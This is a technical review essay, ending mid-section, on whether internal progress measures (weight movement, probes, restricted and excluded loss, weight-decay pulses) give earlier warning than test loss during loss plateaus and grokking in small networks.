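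For 51 bits, four of them relevant, the known formula for majority votes gives an average push of about 0.0011 on a relevant weight and 0.00007 on an irrelevant one. With 32 examples per step, noise makes the push vary by about 0.125 from step to step, roughly 110 times the larger average. But the average push always points the same way, so its total grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the accumulated noise grows only with their square root. If the average push stayed as it was at the start, its total would exceed the accumulated noise after about 12,000 steps.

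This reasoning suggests a progress measure, the largest distance that any weight has moved from its starting value:

$$\rho_t = \max_i \left|w_{t,i} - w_{0,i}\right|.$$

Barak and colleagues plotted the internal measure beside both the loss and the accuracy, and it rose steadily while the other two stayed flat. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with accuracy alone, though they estimated the loss and accuracy from one batch of 8,192 examples. The measure also distinguished these runs from a control run on pure noise.

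They did not date the onset of any of the curves, though, so we can't give a lead time in steps. The measure is also uninformative at the start of a run, because the largest movement grows even when every weight drifts at random. An observer has to wait until it grows clearly faster than random drift would explain, which in the example above could take thousands of steps. Barak and colleagues define a progress measure loosely, as any function of the training state that helps predict when the run will converge. They point out that the step counter would qualify for a program that tries every set of bits in a fixed order.

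The plateau also depends on the network. In networks with 1,000 neurons and a polynomial activation function (the nonlinear step that each neuron applies to its weighted sum), the error began to fall immediately, and fell faster with larger batches. Barak and colleagues found no such effect with the more common activation function used in the neuron above.

### How small a signal the outputs can carry

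A flat curve may hide a real change that is too small to see. For example, suppose the logit of the correct answer (the number the network converts into a probability) is the product of three internal strengths, all equal to $a$. With two possible answers, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-a^3})$, which is 0.693 when $a = 0$. Suppose also that weights unrelated to the task add a different random amount to each input's logit, with a standard deviation of 1. These random amounts barely change how much the loss falls as $a$ grows, but they make the loss vary by about 0.52 from one example to the next. The last column below gives the number of test examples needed for the fall to be twice its standard error.

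| Strength $a$ | Logit $a^3$ | Fall in loss | Test examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 4.3 million |
| 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 68,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.06 | 300 |
| 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.38 | fewer than 10 |

When $a$ has gone a tenth of the way to 1, the loss has completed about a thousandth of its drop. Measuring $a$ directly therefore reveals the change long before a loss averaged over a few thousand examples does. The outputs contain the signal too, but the internal measure resolves smaller changes. On a synthetic task, a program can easily generate four million test examples, enough to detect the signal in the outputs. Fewer would do if the random part of the logit stayed the same between checkpoints, because comparing the same inputs at both would cancel the noise. Someone who knew that the logit was a product of three equal strengths could even plot $a$ from outputs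 alone by taking the cube root of the average logit.

Barak and colleagues prove that something similar happens in a simplified network for sparse parity. It multiplies $k$ weighted sums, each over its own block of bits, and each block has one relevant bit. If all weights start at 1 and training follows the average gradient exactly, only the relevant weights move. Each of them obeys $dv/dt = v^{k-1}$, so for $k = 3$,

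$$v(t) = \frac{1}{1-t},$$

where $t = 1$ is the moment at which the error reaches zero. With 100 bits per block, their formula for the error gives roughly these values:

| Share of training time | Relevant weight $v$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 51.5% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 94% |

The relevant weights change from the start of training and have doubled by the halfway point, when accuracy has risen by only 0.2 percentage points. With 8,192 test examples, the gain in accuracy would reach two standard errors after about 72% of the training time. A continuous metric, the average of the network's output times the label, would reach that threshold after about 66%, or at the halfway point with 68,000 examples.

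A much better behavioral metric for this network is how far the output moves when one input bit is flipped. Flipping the relevant bit in a block changes the output exactly $v$ times as much as flipping any other bit in that block, so three runs of the network, one on the original input and one for each flip, are enough to find $v$. An observer who didn't know the relevant bits could flip all 300 in turn and look for the ones with the largest effect. In this idealized network, the internal measure therefore has a long lead over the loss but none over the best behavioral metric. The networks that Barak and colleagues trained start from random weights, and their outputs depend on those weights less regularly, so the flips would give a noisier measurement. The only behavioral metrics the paper plots are loss and accuracy.

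More test data doesn't help when an internal change has no effect on the outputs. In the product of three strengths, two could rise from 0 to 1 while the third stayed at exactly 0, and the product would stay at 0 for every input. Researchers also can't add test data when a task has only a few thousand possible inputs and they already test on all of them.

### A flat test loss on a small set of inputs

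Arithmetic modulo 61 has this limit, since there are only 3,721 pairs of numbers. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, used it to study the recursive feature machine, a learning method that involves neither a neural network nor gradient descent. The method repeats three steps:

1. It fits a kernel machine, a predictor that compares each new input with the training examples, so that it reproduces the training answers exactly.
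2. It measures how the predictor's outputs respond to small changes in each input coordinate, and stores the result in a matrix.
3. It transforms the inputs with that matrix, which magnifies the coordinates and combinations that matter most, and starts again.

The matrix is (up to a square root) the average gradient outer product, or AGOP:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} J(x_j)\,J(x_j)^{\top},$$

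where $J(x_j)$ contains the rates of change of all outputs with respect to all input coordinates at training example $x_j$.

The training loss was zero in every iteration, so it couldn't warn of a change. For about the first eight iterations, test accuracy stayed near zero and the test loss stayed high and roughly constant. The test loss then began to fall, and a few iterations later accuracy jumped to 100%. To check whether averaging over the 61 possible answers had hidden an early improvement, Mallinar and colleagues plotted the error on the correct answer's output alone, and it was flat for just as long.

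Meanwhile, two measures of the matrix improved steadily. The first, circulant deviation, uses the fact that within one block of the final matrix, the entries along each diagonal are equal (the diagonals wrap around at the edges). It is the total variance along those diagonals divided by the overall size of the block, so a perfect pattern scores zero. It improved almost linearly over the first ten iterations. The second, AGOP alignment, is the cosine similarity between the current matrix and the one at the end of training.

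The pattern also has a causal role. When Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with a random matrix that had the same striped structure, ordinary kernel machines learned the task without any feature learning. A neural network trained on 17.5% of the pairs reached perfect test accuracy within several hundred epochs (passes through the training data) with the transformed inputs, but did not reach it in 3,000 epochs with ordinary inputs.

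Mallinar and colleagues conclude that sudden improvements are not generally a "mirage", because neither accuracy nor a continuous metric predicted this one. Their evidence is good for the loss over training time. When they varied the amount of training data instead, accuracy jumped when the training set reached about a quarter of the pairs, but the test loss improved gradually. Even over training time, the loss may not be exactly flat, because the plots are too coarse to show a change in the fourth decimal place. With a fixed set of test pairs and a predictor that involves no randomness beyond the choice of training pairs, even a change that small would be real.

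Mallinar and colleagues acknowledge that both measures also depend on hindsight. AGOP alignment compares each matrix with the final one, so it must end at 1 even in a run that never generalizes. Circulant deviation can be used only after someone has recognized the pattern. For multiplication and division, the stripes appear only after one reorders the rows and columns by discrete logarithm, a step from group theory that few people would think of before seeing the solution.

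It is also debatable whether these measures are internal. The AGOP describes how outputs respond to changes in inputs, and anyone who can feed the predictor arbitrary vectors could estimate it by changing one coordinate at a time slightly and recording the outputs. This is close to the bit-flipping test for parity. The result shows that the test loss doesn't reflect a change, but a better-chosen behavioral metric might have detected it. Such a test would be harder to run on a language model that accepts only whole tokens, because its users can't change an input by a small amount.

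Mallinar and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks with one hidden layer for 50 epochs and found a period of only 5 to 10 epochs in which circulant deviation and AGOP alignment both improved while the test loss did not. For addition and subtraction, AGOP alignment rose from the beginning, but circulant deviation was slow to start improving.

### Quiet features

One can look for the individual steps of a network's computation instead of comparing its weights or responses with a finished solution. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, using transformers on ten tasks: binary addition, binary multiplication, a majority vote among majority votes, maximum subarray (finding the run of numbers with the largest sum), choosing activities that don't overlap, and five graph problems. In six of the tasks, the validation loss had a slow phase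 followed by a fast one. During the slow phase, the loss declined gently for multiplication and breadth-first search (which visits the points of a graph in order of their distance from a starting point) and stayed roughly constant for the other four.

Naidu and colleagues then trained linear probes to find the intermediate quantities that a textbook algorithm would compute, such as the carry at each position in an addition problem. They trained each probe on 10,000 examples and tested it on 1,000 new ones. They used a separate probe for every layer and every position in the text, and at each position kept the layer with the lowest training loss. As a baseline, they repeated this with a network of the same design but random weights. The baseline is needed because an untrained network's activations still contain a good deal of information about its input, and a probe can learn to extract some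 of it.

For several tasks, the probes beat the baseline while the loss was still in its slow phase. Naidu and colleagues call features detected this early quiet features, and those that appear during or after the drop in loss loud features. Most of their curves are plotted against training compute, and each point is a separate run with its own compute budget. A feature that appears "before" the drop on such a curve was present in a smaller run that had finished without solving the task. They also found quiet features when they followed individual runs over time.

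To test whether the features matter, they removed them. If a probe computes $w^{\top}x + b$ from an activation vector $x$, they replaced $x$ with the nearest vector for which the result is zero:

$$x^{*} = x - \frac{w^{\top}x + b}{\lVert w \rVert^{2}}\,w.$$

The probe then gives each value of the feature a probability of 50%. As a control, they removed random directions. The effect on the test loss varied widely:

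| Task (size) | Feature | No removal | Feature removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition (16 bits) | carry | $7.5 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.031 | $7.8 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| Addition (64 bits) | carry | $8.0 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.046 | $2.2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Addition (16 bits) | next bit of first number | $7.5 \times 10^{-10}$ | $7.5 \times 10^{-10}$ | $8.5 \times 10^{-10}$ |
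| Addition (32 bits) | next bit of first number | $1.5 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.789 | $3.5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Multiplication (16 bits) | carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Maximum subarray (64 numbers) | whether the previous number is negative | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Breadth-first search (11 points) | queue of points to visit | 0.001 | 0.128 | 0.005 |

Removing the carry from a network doing 16-bit addition raises the loss by a factor of about 40 million, but only to 0.031. Guessing each bit would give 0.69, so the network keeps most of its ability, perhaps because the removal affects only one direction at each position, or because later layers can recompute the carry.

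The larger problem is when the networks were tested. Naidu and colleagues don't say which checkpoint they used, but a network with a loss below one in a billion is well past the plateau, and every starting loss in the table is that of a network that has solved the task or nearly solved it. The experiment shows that finished networks use most of these features, but not that a network on the plateau was already using them, or that the direction a probe finds on the plateau is the one the finished network relies on.

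Removing a feature during the plateau would have been more informative. If the loss rose, even slightly, the feature would already be affecting the outputs, and a sensitive behavioral metric might have detected it. If the outputs didn't change, the feature would be present but unused, and an internal measure could detect it when a behavioral metric could not, however much test data was available. Continuing to remove the feature as training went on could also show whether the drop came later.

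For many quiet features, probe loss falls as the training budget grows and then rises again after the transition, which means they have become harder to read. Naidu and colleagues suggest that networks with the largest budgets may learn a different representation, but they do not investigate this. The network might use such a feature while learning the solution and then discard it, or it might still compute the feature in a form that a linear probe can't read. The feature might also be a by-product of early training that plays no part in the final solution, though the removal experiments make this unlikely for features such as the carry.

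A feature that reliably appeared before a drop in the loss and then vanished would still be a useful warning, even if it was only a by-product. But Naidu and colleagues don't report how often the feature appears in runs where no drop follows, which is needed to judge its false-alarm rate. A feature that comes and goes is also hard to monitor, because a low reading could mean that the change is still to come or that it has already happened.

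### What a probe can read and a network can use

Naidu and colleagues suggest that the loss stays flat because these tasks are all-or-nothing, so a network that gets only some of the carries right still makes errors. This can't be the whole explanation for addition, because the loss is computed on each output bit separately, given the correct bits before it, and the numbers are written from the least significant bit upwards. A network that could use the right carry at the third position would predict that bit better, even if it got the tenth wrong.

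However, the paper reports only the mean loss over output positions, and on the addition, multiplication and maximum subarray tasks, the quiet features appeared first at early positions. If a network learned the first three bits of a 17-bit answer perfectly and guessed the rest, the mean loss would fall from 0.69 to 0.57. That drop would be almost invisible on a logarithmic axis that extends below one billionth, but a separate curve for each position would show it clearly.

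Yet the loss at each position could also have stayed flat, because each output bit is the parity of three bits. It is 1 when an odd number of the carry and the two input bits at that position are 1. Knowing only the carry doesn't help predict the output bit, just as knowing only one of the three relevant bits doesn't help with sparse parity. In the addition experiments, the probes found the carry during the slow phase, but Naidu and colleagues plot the next bit of the first number among the loud features, although they also include it in their table of quiet-feature removals. A network that had computed the carry but hadn't yet retrieved the matching input bits would show no improvement at any position.

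In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) study this gap between the information a network contains and the information it uses. They divide a network into an encoder, which turns an input into a list of activations, and a readout, the final layer that turns those activations into answers. They then train a new linear probe on the activations, using the network's training examples, and compare its test accuracy with the network's. If the probe does better, the activations already support better answers than the readout gives. On sparse parity, modular addition and the composition of permutations, they found that representations improved gradually before the networks generalized, while the readout still favored the training examples.

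A probe's success doesn't show that the network will ever use what the probe finds. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, note that activations often contain structure beyond what the final output uses. They compared learned probes with fixed random projections, which can't learn the task, and found that the two can change differently during training. A rising curve may therefore depend on which probe is used.

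In an addition task, a probe can partly predict the carry even if the network has not learned to add. Outside the first few positions, the previous output bit alone predicts the carry correctly about three times in four, because a carry is likely if that bit is 0 and unlikely if it is 1. If the network learned only to copy that bit forward, a probe could lower its loss on the carry from 0.69 to about 0.56. The random-weight baseline accounts for some of this drop, since random layers also mix in earlier bits, but a trained network can copy them much more cleanly. Only a probe loss well below 0.56 would be good evidence that the network computes the carry.

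### Other signs in the outputs during a plateau

In similar tasks, researchers have found progress by measuring performance on separate parts of the task. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) splits the training loss of a small transformer by digit and by type of calculation. For one digit, the loss on sums that need a carry lagged behind the loss on sums that don't, and sums in which a carry passes through several digits remained difficult. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024) tracks test accuracy for each digit during training and concludes that a transformer can handle different tokens independently.

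Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, come closest to making the comparison that Naidu and colleagues left out. In their main task, a small transformer reads 16 numbers and must output a copy of the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. The network learned to copy the first number early, while the overall loss was still high. At the other positions, it began by repeating itself, and within about 50 steps, about 80% of its outputs were the same as the next one.

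Between steps 50 and 150 the loss barely fell. Gopalani and Hu tracked an internal measure over this period, the share of attention that falls on the right inputs:

$$\text{attention progress} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}\left|A_{ij}\right|}{\sum_{(i,j)}\left|A_{ij}\right|},$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the weight that output position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $\Omega$ is the set of pairs that the correct solution uses. It rose noticeably before the sudden drop in the loss. But over the same 100 steps the outputs also became less repetitive, and one can measure repetition without access to the network's internals or even to the right answers. Gopalani and Hu don't date the two onsets, so attention may have moved first, but its lead over repetition must be much shorter than its lead over the drop in the loss.

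They also intervened during training, which the removal experiments on quiet features did not do. Multiplying attention to the right inputs by ten from the first step made the network converge sooner, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged the plateau. This is good evidence that the attention pattern limits how fast the network learns. The attention pattern is also a more specific warning than repetition, which could fall whenever a network starts to vary its outputs, even if they are not becoming more accurate. But measuring it requires already knowing which inputs the finished network will attend to.

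## Grokking: measures built from the known solution

Barez and colleagues describe grokking as the setting where progress measures have been demonstrated most completely. On small arithmetic tasks, researchers can work out the finished network's whole algorithm, so they know exactly what to look for in earlier checkpoints. How much warning these measures give depends on how the test loss behaves in the meantime, and in at least one kind of grokking the test loss falls from the first step.

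### A sharp rise from a steadily falling loss

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, studied a model simple enough to solve with pen and paper. A "teacher" multiplies each input coordinate by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A "student" of the same form learns the teacher's weights from examples with random Gaussian inputs, by reducing the squared difference between its answers and the teacher's. The answers are real numbers and never match exactly, so accuracy needs a cutoff, and an answer is right if its squared error is below $\epsilon$. With many test examples, accuracy then depends only on the test loss:

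$$\text{accuracy} = \operatorname{erf}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{2 \times \text{test loss}}}\right),$$

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1.

In one of their settings, inputs have 1,000 coordinates, the student learns from about 1,110 examples with a learning rate of 0.01, and the cutoff is 0.001. Their formulas give roughly these values:

| Step | Test loss | Test accuracy |
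|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.5% |
| 420 | 0.1 | 8% |
| 4,500 | 0.01 | 25% |
| 14,700 | 0.001 | 68% |
| 22,900 | 0.00025 | 95% |

Training accuracy reaches 95% near step 2,400, and the student groks about 20,000 steps later. But the test loss has already fallen by 90% at step 420, when accuracy is still 8%.

The delay arises because the training inputs vary much less in some directions than in others. An error in the student's weights along a direction with little variation hardly affects its training answers, so the gradient corrects it slowly. New inputs vary equally in all directions, so the same error counts in full on the test. If $\lambda$ is the number of input coordinates divided by the number of training examples, then late in training

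$$\text{test loss} \approx \frac{\text{training loss}}{(1-\sqrt{\lambda})^2}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$, the test loss is about 380 times the training loss, and it falls below any given cutoff much later. As the cutoff gets stricter, the delay approaches $\log\frac{1}{1-\sqrt{\lambda}}$ divided by $2\eta(1-\sqrt{\lambda})^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. That limit is about 56,000 steps here.

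In this model, the natural measure built from the known solution is the squared distance between the student's weights and the teacher's. That distance equals the test loss, so it can't change earlier than the test loss does. Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this setting is "an artifact of the definition of accuracy". *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports grokking in other linear models and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for predicting from known examples. A late rise in test accuracy therefore needn't mean that a network has switched from memorizing to understanding.

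This argument doesn't cover every case of grokking. Levi and colleagues call the exact link between accuracy and loss a peculiarity of their model, and their derivation assumes Gaussian inputs and squared error. The formulas also fitted well when they extended the derivation to networks with one hidden layer, but they call that evidence preliminary. More importantly, the test loss behaves differently when small transformers learn modular addition. It stays high for thousands of steps and then drops suddenly, so a cutoff in the scoring can't account for the whole jump in accuracy.

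### Addition as rotation

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. Each update used every training pair, so an epoch was a single step. They applied weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, and test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs.

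They then worked out how the finished network adds. It treats numbers as angles, so that adding two numbers means adding two rotations. A full turn leads back to the starting point, just as 113 leads back to 0 in this arithmetic. For a whole number $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network calculates as follows:

1. The embedding, a table that turns each number into a list of activations, supplies the sines and cosines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$.
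2. The attention layer and the layer after it combine these into $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, using identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$.
3. The output layer gives each possible answer $c$ a logit of approximately

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(w_k(a+b-c)\right),$$

which is largest when $c$ is the right answer.

One frequency $k$ is not enough to separate the right answer clearly from every wrong one. With $k = 14$, an answer that is off by 8 has a cosine of 0.998, close to the right answer's 1. Adding the cosine for $k = 35$, which is −0.990 for the same wrong answer, makes the gap large. The main network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

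The evidence for this account is strong. The formula explains 95% of the variance in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with the formula's values, the test loss fell from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$. Four networks trained from other random seeds used the same method with different sets of three or four frequencies. Removing those frequencies from the outputs raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, above the 4.7 of random guessing.

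### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues used this knowledge to define two measures. Both start from the network's logits on all 113 × 113 inputs, written as a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$.

Restricted loss is the loss computed after removing everything from the network's outputs except a constant and the waves in $a+b$ at the five key frequencies. It falls when the general solution alone can give the right answers. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. If the network has memorized its training pairs, its outputs should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five of them should raise the loss only a little. If it relies on the general solution, the excluded loss should be high.

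Using these curves, they divided training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

A circuit here is the part of a network that carries out a particular computation. On this account, the network gradually builds the circuit for rotation while it still depends on memorized answers. Weight decay favors the circuit because the circuit reaches the same training loss with smaller weights. Once the circuit is complete, weight decay removes the memorized answers, and test performance jumps only after that.

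Unlike most results on grokking, this one includes a comparison with test loss. Excluded loss began to rise near epoch 1,400, about 8,000 epochs before test loss suddenly dropped. In the plots, restricted loss also falls before test loss, and its slope changes again when test performance starts to jump. But Nanda and colleagues say only that restricted loss began to fall during the circuit-formation phase, so it could have led test loss by anything up to 8,000 epochs. Restricted loss also fell before test loss in the four other runs.

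There is also some evidence that the measures avoid false alarms. A network trained without weight decay never generalized, and its excluded loss did not rise. But this is only one typical run, which is not enough to estimate a false-alarm rate. The measures also don't predict when the jump will happen. Memorization ended near epoch 1,400 in all five runs, but the later phases came at different times. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when a transition will happen.

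In the modular-addition runs of *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), the loss on training pairs, which the network already answered correctly, changed by less than 8% while test accuracy climbed from zero to above 90%. A refit that used only the training pairs reached 90% test accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network itself did. These figures don't show when test loss first fell, so they don't establish whether the refit improved before test loss did.

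### How confident errors keep the test loss high

Test loss can remain high while a general solution grows, because memorization leaves the network with confident and essentially arbitrary answers to unseen inputs. A task with two possible answers shows the arithmetic. Call the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one the margin, $m$. The loss on one example is

$$\log\left(1+e^{-m}\right),$$

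which is nearly zero for a large positive margin and roughly $-m$ for a large negative one. A confident error is therefore expensive, and a confident right answer elsewhere can't make up for it.

Suppose the general solution adds a constant $g$ to the margin on every test example, while leftovers from memorization add random noise with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Guessing would give a loss of 0.69.

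| General solution $g$ | Leftovers $s$ | Accuracy | Mean test loss | Loss at the average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50% | 4.1 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 10 | 54% | 3.6 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 10 | 62% | 2.7 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 1 | 99.9% | 0.075 | 0.049 |

In the third row, the general solution alone would answer every question correctly, but the mean test loss is still about four times that of guessing. In the fourth row, the general solution is no stronger and only the leftovers have shrunk, but accuracy has jumped from 62% to 99.9%. Nanda and colleagues call this change cleanup. The last column behaves like restricted loss because their filter in effect averages the outputs over many inputs before scoring them, so leftovers that differ between inputs largely cancel.

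This kind of masking explains why the test loss stays high better than why it stays flat. In the table, the mean test loss falls by a third as $g$ goes from 0 to 3. The leftovers would have to grow from 10 to about 13.5 over that range to keep it constant. Nanda and colleagues don't report how widely the margins were spread, so we can't tell whether something like this happened. A modest fall would also be easy to miss on a logarithmic axis that extends down to the final loss of $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$, because the drop from 4.1 to 2.7 takes up only about 2% of the height.

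Filtering adds little for someone who tests for small changes in the mean loss. With 1,024 test examples and leftovers of 10, the mean test loss has fallen by two standard errors once $g$ reaches about 0.74, and the average margin has risen by two standard errors once $g$ reaches about 0.63. But a change in mean test loss is harder to interpret, because the loss also changes when the leftovers grow or shrink.

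In a side experiment on five-digit addition, Nanda and colleagues also plotted the loss for each output token. The loss for one token fell suddenly around step 270, but this drop wasn't visible in the average loss because it overlapped with the end of an earlier drop for another token.

### Fifty epochs on parity matching

*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) compared measures of this kind directly with the test loss. In its main task, parity matching, a network must tell whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity (both odd or both even). The network had four hidden layers, trained on 267 of the 2,304 possible pairs, and was tested on 1,024 others. In the paper's example run, it fitted the training pairs by epoch 375 but reached 95% test accuracy only at epoch 9,625.

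They adapted restricted loss to this task and computed it for four runs. Restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss did. They took readings every 25 epochs at that stage, so the lead was about two readings. Excluded loss kept falling during the plateau and began to rise only around the time of generalization, without the long rise seen in modular addition.

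Lin and Wang also adapted two measures from the work of Barak and colleagues on sparse parity. The first, the distance of the weights from their starting values, levelled off early in training. The second is the share of the fourth hidden layer's activation energy (the sum of squared amplitudes) that lies in the pattern corresponding to matching parity. This share stayed near zero throughout the plateau and rose at about the same time as the test loss fell, so it had no clear lead over the test loss.

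The energy share may have missed an early change, for the same reason mean test loss can. If the parity pattern has a tenth of the amplitude of everything else in the layer, it has only 1% of the energy, which looks like zero on an ordinary plot. An earlier layer might also have changed sooner. But restricted loss, which removes most of the interference, stayed near chance too. Averaged over all inputs, the outputs barely favored the right answers, so confident errors could not have been masking much of a general solution. Not all grokking, therefore, involves the long, gradual growth seen in modular addition.

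The four runs compared here were not typical of the task. Lin and Wang trained 1,000 networks, of which 177 ended with at least 95% test accuracy. Of those, 105 also had a plateau of at least 5,000 epochs followed by a fairly sharp rise, and the four runs came from that group. The result shows that restricted loss can fail to give early warning, but not how often it does.

### What short changes in weight decay reveal

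Lin and Wang did find an earlier change in these networks, by intervening in training. Every 25 epochs along the plateau, they made ten copies of the complete training state. They raised or lowered the weight decay in each copy by between 0.05 and 0.25, from a normal value of 5.0, and restored it after 500 epochs. They then trained each copy until its test accuracy passed a threshold $\alpha$, and recorded how far the pulse had shifted that moment:

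$$\Delta T_\alpha = T_\alpha(\text{with pulse}) - T_\alpha(\text{without}).$$

In the example run, pulses that started before about epoch 5,000 had no consistent effect. A stronger increase in weight decay could make the network generalize earlier or later. For pulses that started after about epoch 5,000 to 5,500, larger increases in weight decay led to earlier generalization and larger decreases led to later generalization. When this pattern began, test accuracy was still at chance and would not reach 90% for roughly another 4,000 epochs.

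The overall size of the weights doesn't explain the change, because it stayed within about 4% of its earlier value throughout the plateau. Lin and Wang also compared each copy's solution with that of the unperturbed network. They measured the test loss along a straight line between the two sets of weights, each taken when its network first reached 95% test accuracy. After early pulses, the line crossed a region of high loss, so the two networks had found separate solutions. This barrier almost vanished after later pulses, which could still change when the network generalized but had little influence on which solution it reached.

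They saw the same pattern in sparse parity and in modular addition, where they used 16 unselected runs. They trained 239,260 copies in total. They also briefly changed a different weight penalty, which pushes many weights to zero. The direction of the effect again became consistent before generalization, but a clear ordering by strength appeared only closer to generalization.

The 4,000-epoch lead is over accuracy, and Lin and Wang give no matching figure for test loss. The lead over test loss is probably still thousands of epochs in the example run, since test loss began to fall only towards the end of the plateau. This is good evidence that the network changes in an important way while both accuracy and test loss look flat.

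But nobody could have used the change as an alarm, because the effect of a pulse at epoch 5,000 is known only after the copies have generalized, thousands of epochs later. Training one unperturbed copy to the end would show whether and when the network generalizes, with a tenth of the compute. We also can't measure the method's false alarm rate, because $\Delta T_\alpha$ isn't defined for a network that never reaches the threshold.

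A practical alarm would need an effect visible soon after the pulse. The closest candidate is the direction the weights move afterwards. In three runs, copies that received a pulse when the effects first became ordered followed nearly the same path as the unperturbed network, while copies that received one 500 epochs earlier clearly departed from it. But Lin and Wang fitted the axes for this comparison to paths that ran up to epoch 10,000, so the comparison doesn't show how soon one could tell the two cases apart.

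### A measure of the inside or of the outputs

Restricted and excluded loss use only the network's outputs, although Barez and colleagues cite Nanda and colleagues for the idea that a progress measure is internal. Log-probabilities would work as well as logits, because the two differ only by an amount that is the same for all 113 answers to a given input, and this amount cancels in the calculation of either loss. By the definitions used here, both losses are therefore continuous behavioral metrics, though unusually specialized ones.

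Lin and Wang's version is simpler still. They arrange the logits in a 48 × 48 grid and extract the part that matches the correct checkerboard pattern, which is $+1$ where the parities match and $-1$ where they don't. The strength of that pattern is

$$\bar{m} = \frac{1}{2304}\sum_{i,j}(-1)^{i+j}\,\text{logit}(i,j).$$

Multiplying each logit by the correct sign gives the margin on that input, so $\bar{m}$ is the average margin. Apart from a constant shift in the logits, restricted loss is $\log(1+e^{-\bar{m}})$. Computing it requires the right answers but no knowledge of how the network finds them. It can be estimated from a random sample of inputs instead of the full grid. Leaving out the training pairs would improve the measure, because their memorized answers also raise the average.

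If excluded loss counts as a behavioral metric, the best continuous behavioral metric in modular addition moved near epoch 1,400, and its lead of about 8,000 epochs over test loss is a lead of one behavioral metric over another. The measures that Nanda and colleagues took directly from the weights had no clear lead over excluded loss. The sum of squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation, while excluded loss was rising. The concentration of the weights in a few frequencies rose only slowly until cleanup, then sharply.

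Looking inside the network was still useful because it showed which waves to keep. Nanda and colleagues found the five key frequencies by analyzing the trained network's weights. They might also have found them from its outputs, since a Fourier transform of the logits has only 20 large components, all at those frequencies. Either way, the frequencies differ between seeds, and researchers can identify them only after training.

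In a footnote, they mention a variant that an observer could calculate during training without knowing which frequencies the network would eventually use. One computes excluded loss separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and takes the highest value. They report that the resulting curves look broadly similar. The observer would still have to expect a solution made of waves. Chou and colleagues similarly point out that each measure in this family depends on the algebraic structure of one particular task.

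The filters for modular addition also need far more output than an ordinary evaluation collects. Nanda and colleagues used the logits of all 113 possible answers for each of the 12,769 inputs. Nobody can list every possible input to a language model, and an outside evaluator may see the probabilities of only a few likely tokens.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, propose a measure that does come from inside the network and is much easier to calculate. It is the average distance between the embeddings of neighbouring numbers,

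$$\text{MED} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=0}^{p-1}\left\lVert \phi(i+1)-\phi(i)\right\rVert,$$

where $p$ is the modulus, $\phi(i)$ is the embedding of the number $i$, and $\phi(p)$ stands for $\phi(0)$. In networks trained with moduli of 47, 97, 211 and 379, it changed almost in step with the test loss. Gu and colleagues present this close match as the measure's main merit, but it also means that the measure has little or no lead over the test loss. It could be useful to someone who has no test examples, since it requires only the weights.

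Their theory suggests the measure would give false alarms. They argue that weight decay makes the embeddings more uniform, and that generalization also depends on which pairs the training set contains. In one experiment with a modulus of 97, they trained only on pairs whose first number was above 67, and test accuracy never rose above 8%. If weight decay also makes the embeddings more uniform in such a network, the measure will fall even though the network does not generalize.

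## Signals from gradients, weights and representations that need no known solution

To compute restricted loss, one has to know which solution the network will reach. Nobody knows that for a new task, so a practical warning would have to come from measurements that make sense for any network. Xu's commutator defect needs only gradients on training examples. Other general-purpose measures track how well a network's activations separate the classes, or how they cluster. (The local learning coefficient, an estimate of how many parameters a network effectively uses, also belongs to this group, and researchers have applied it to language models.)

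### Two training steps in both orders

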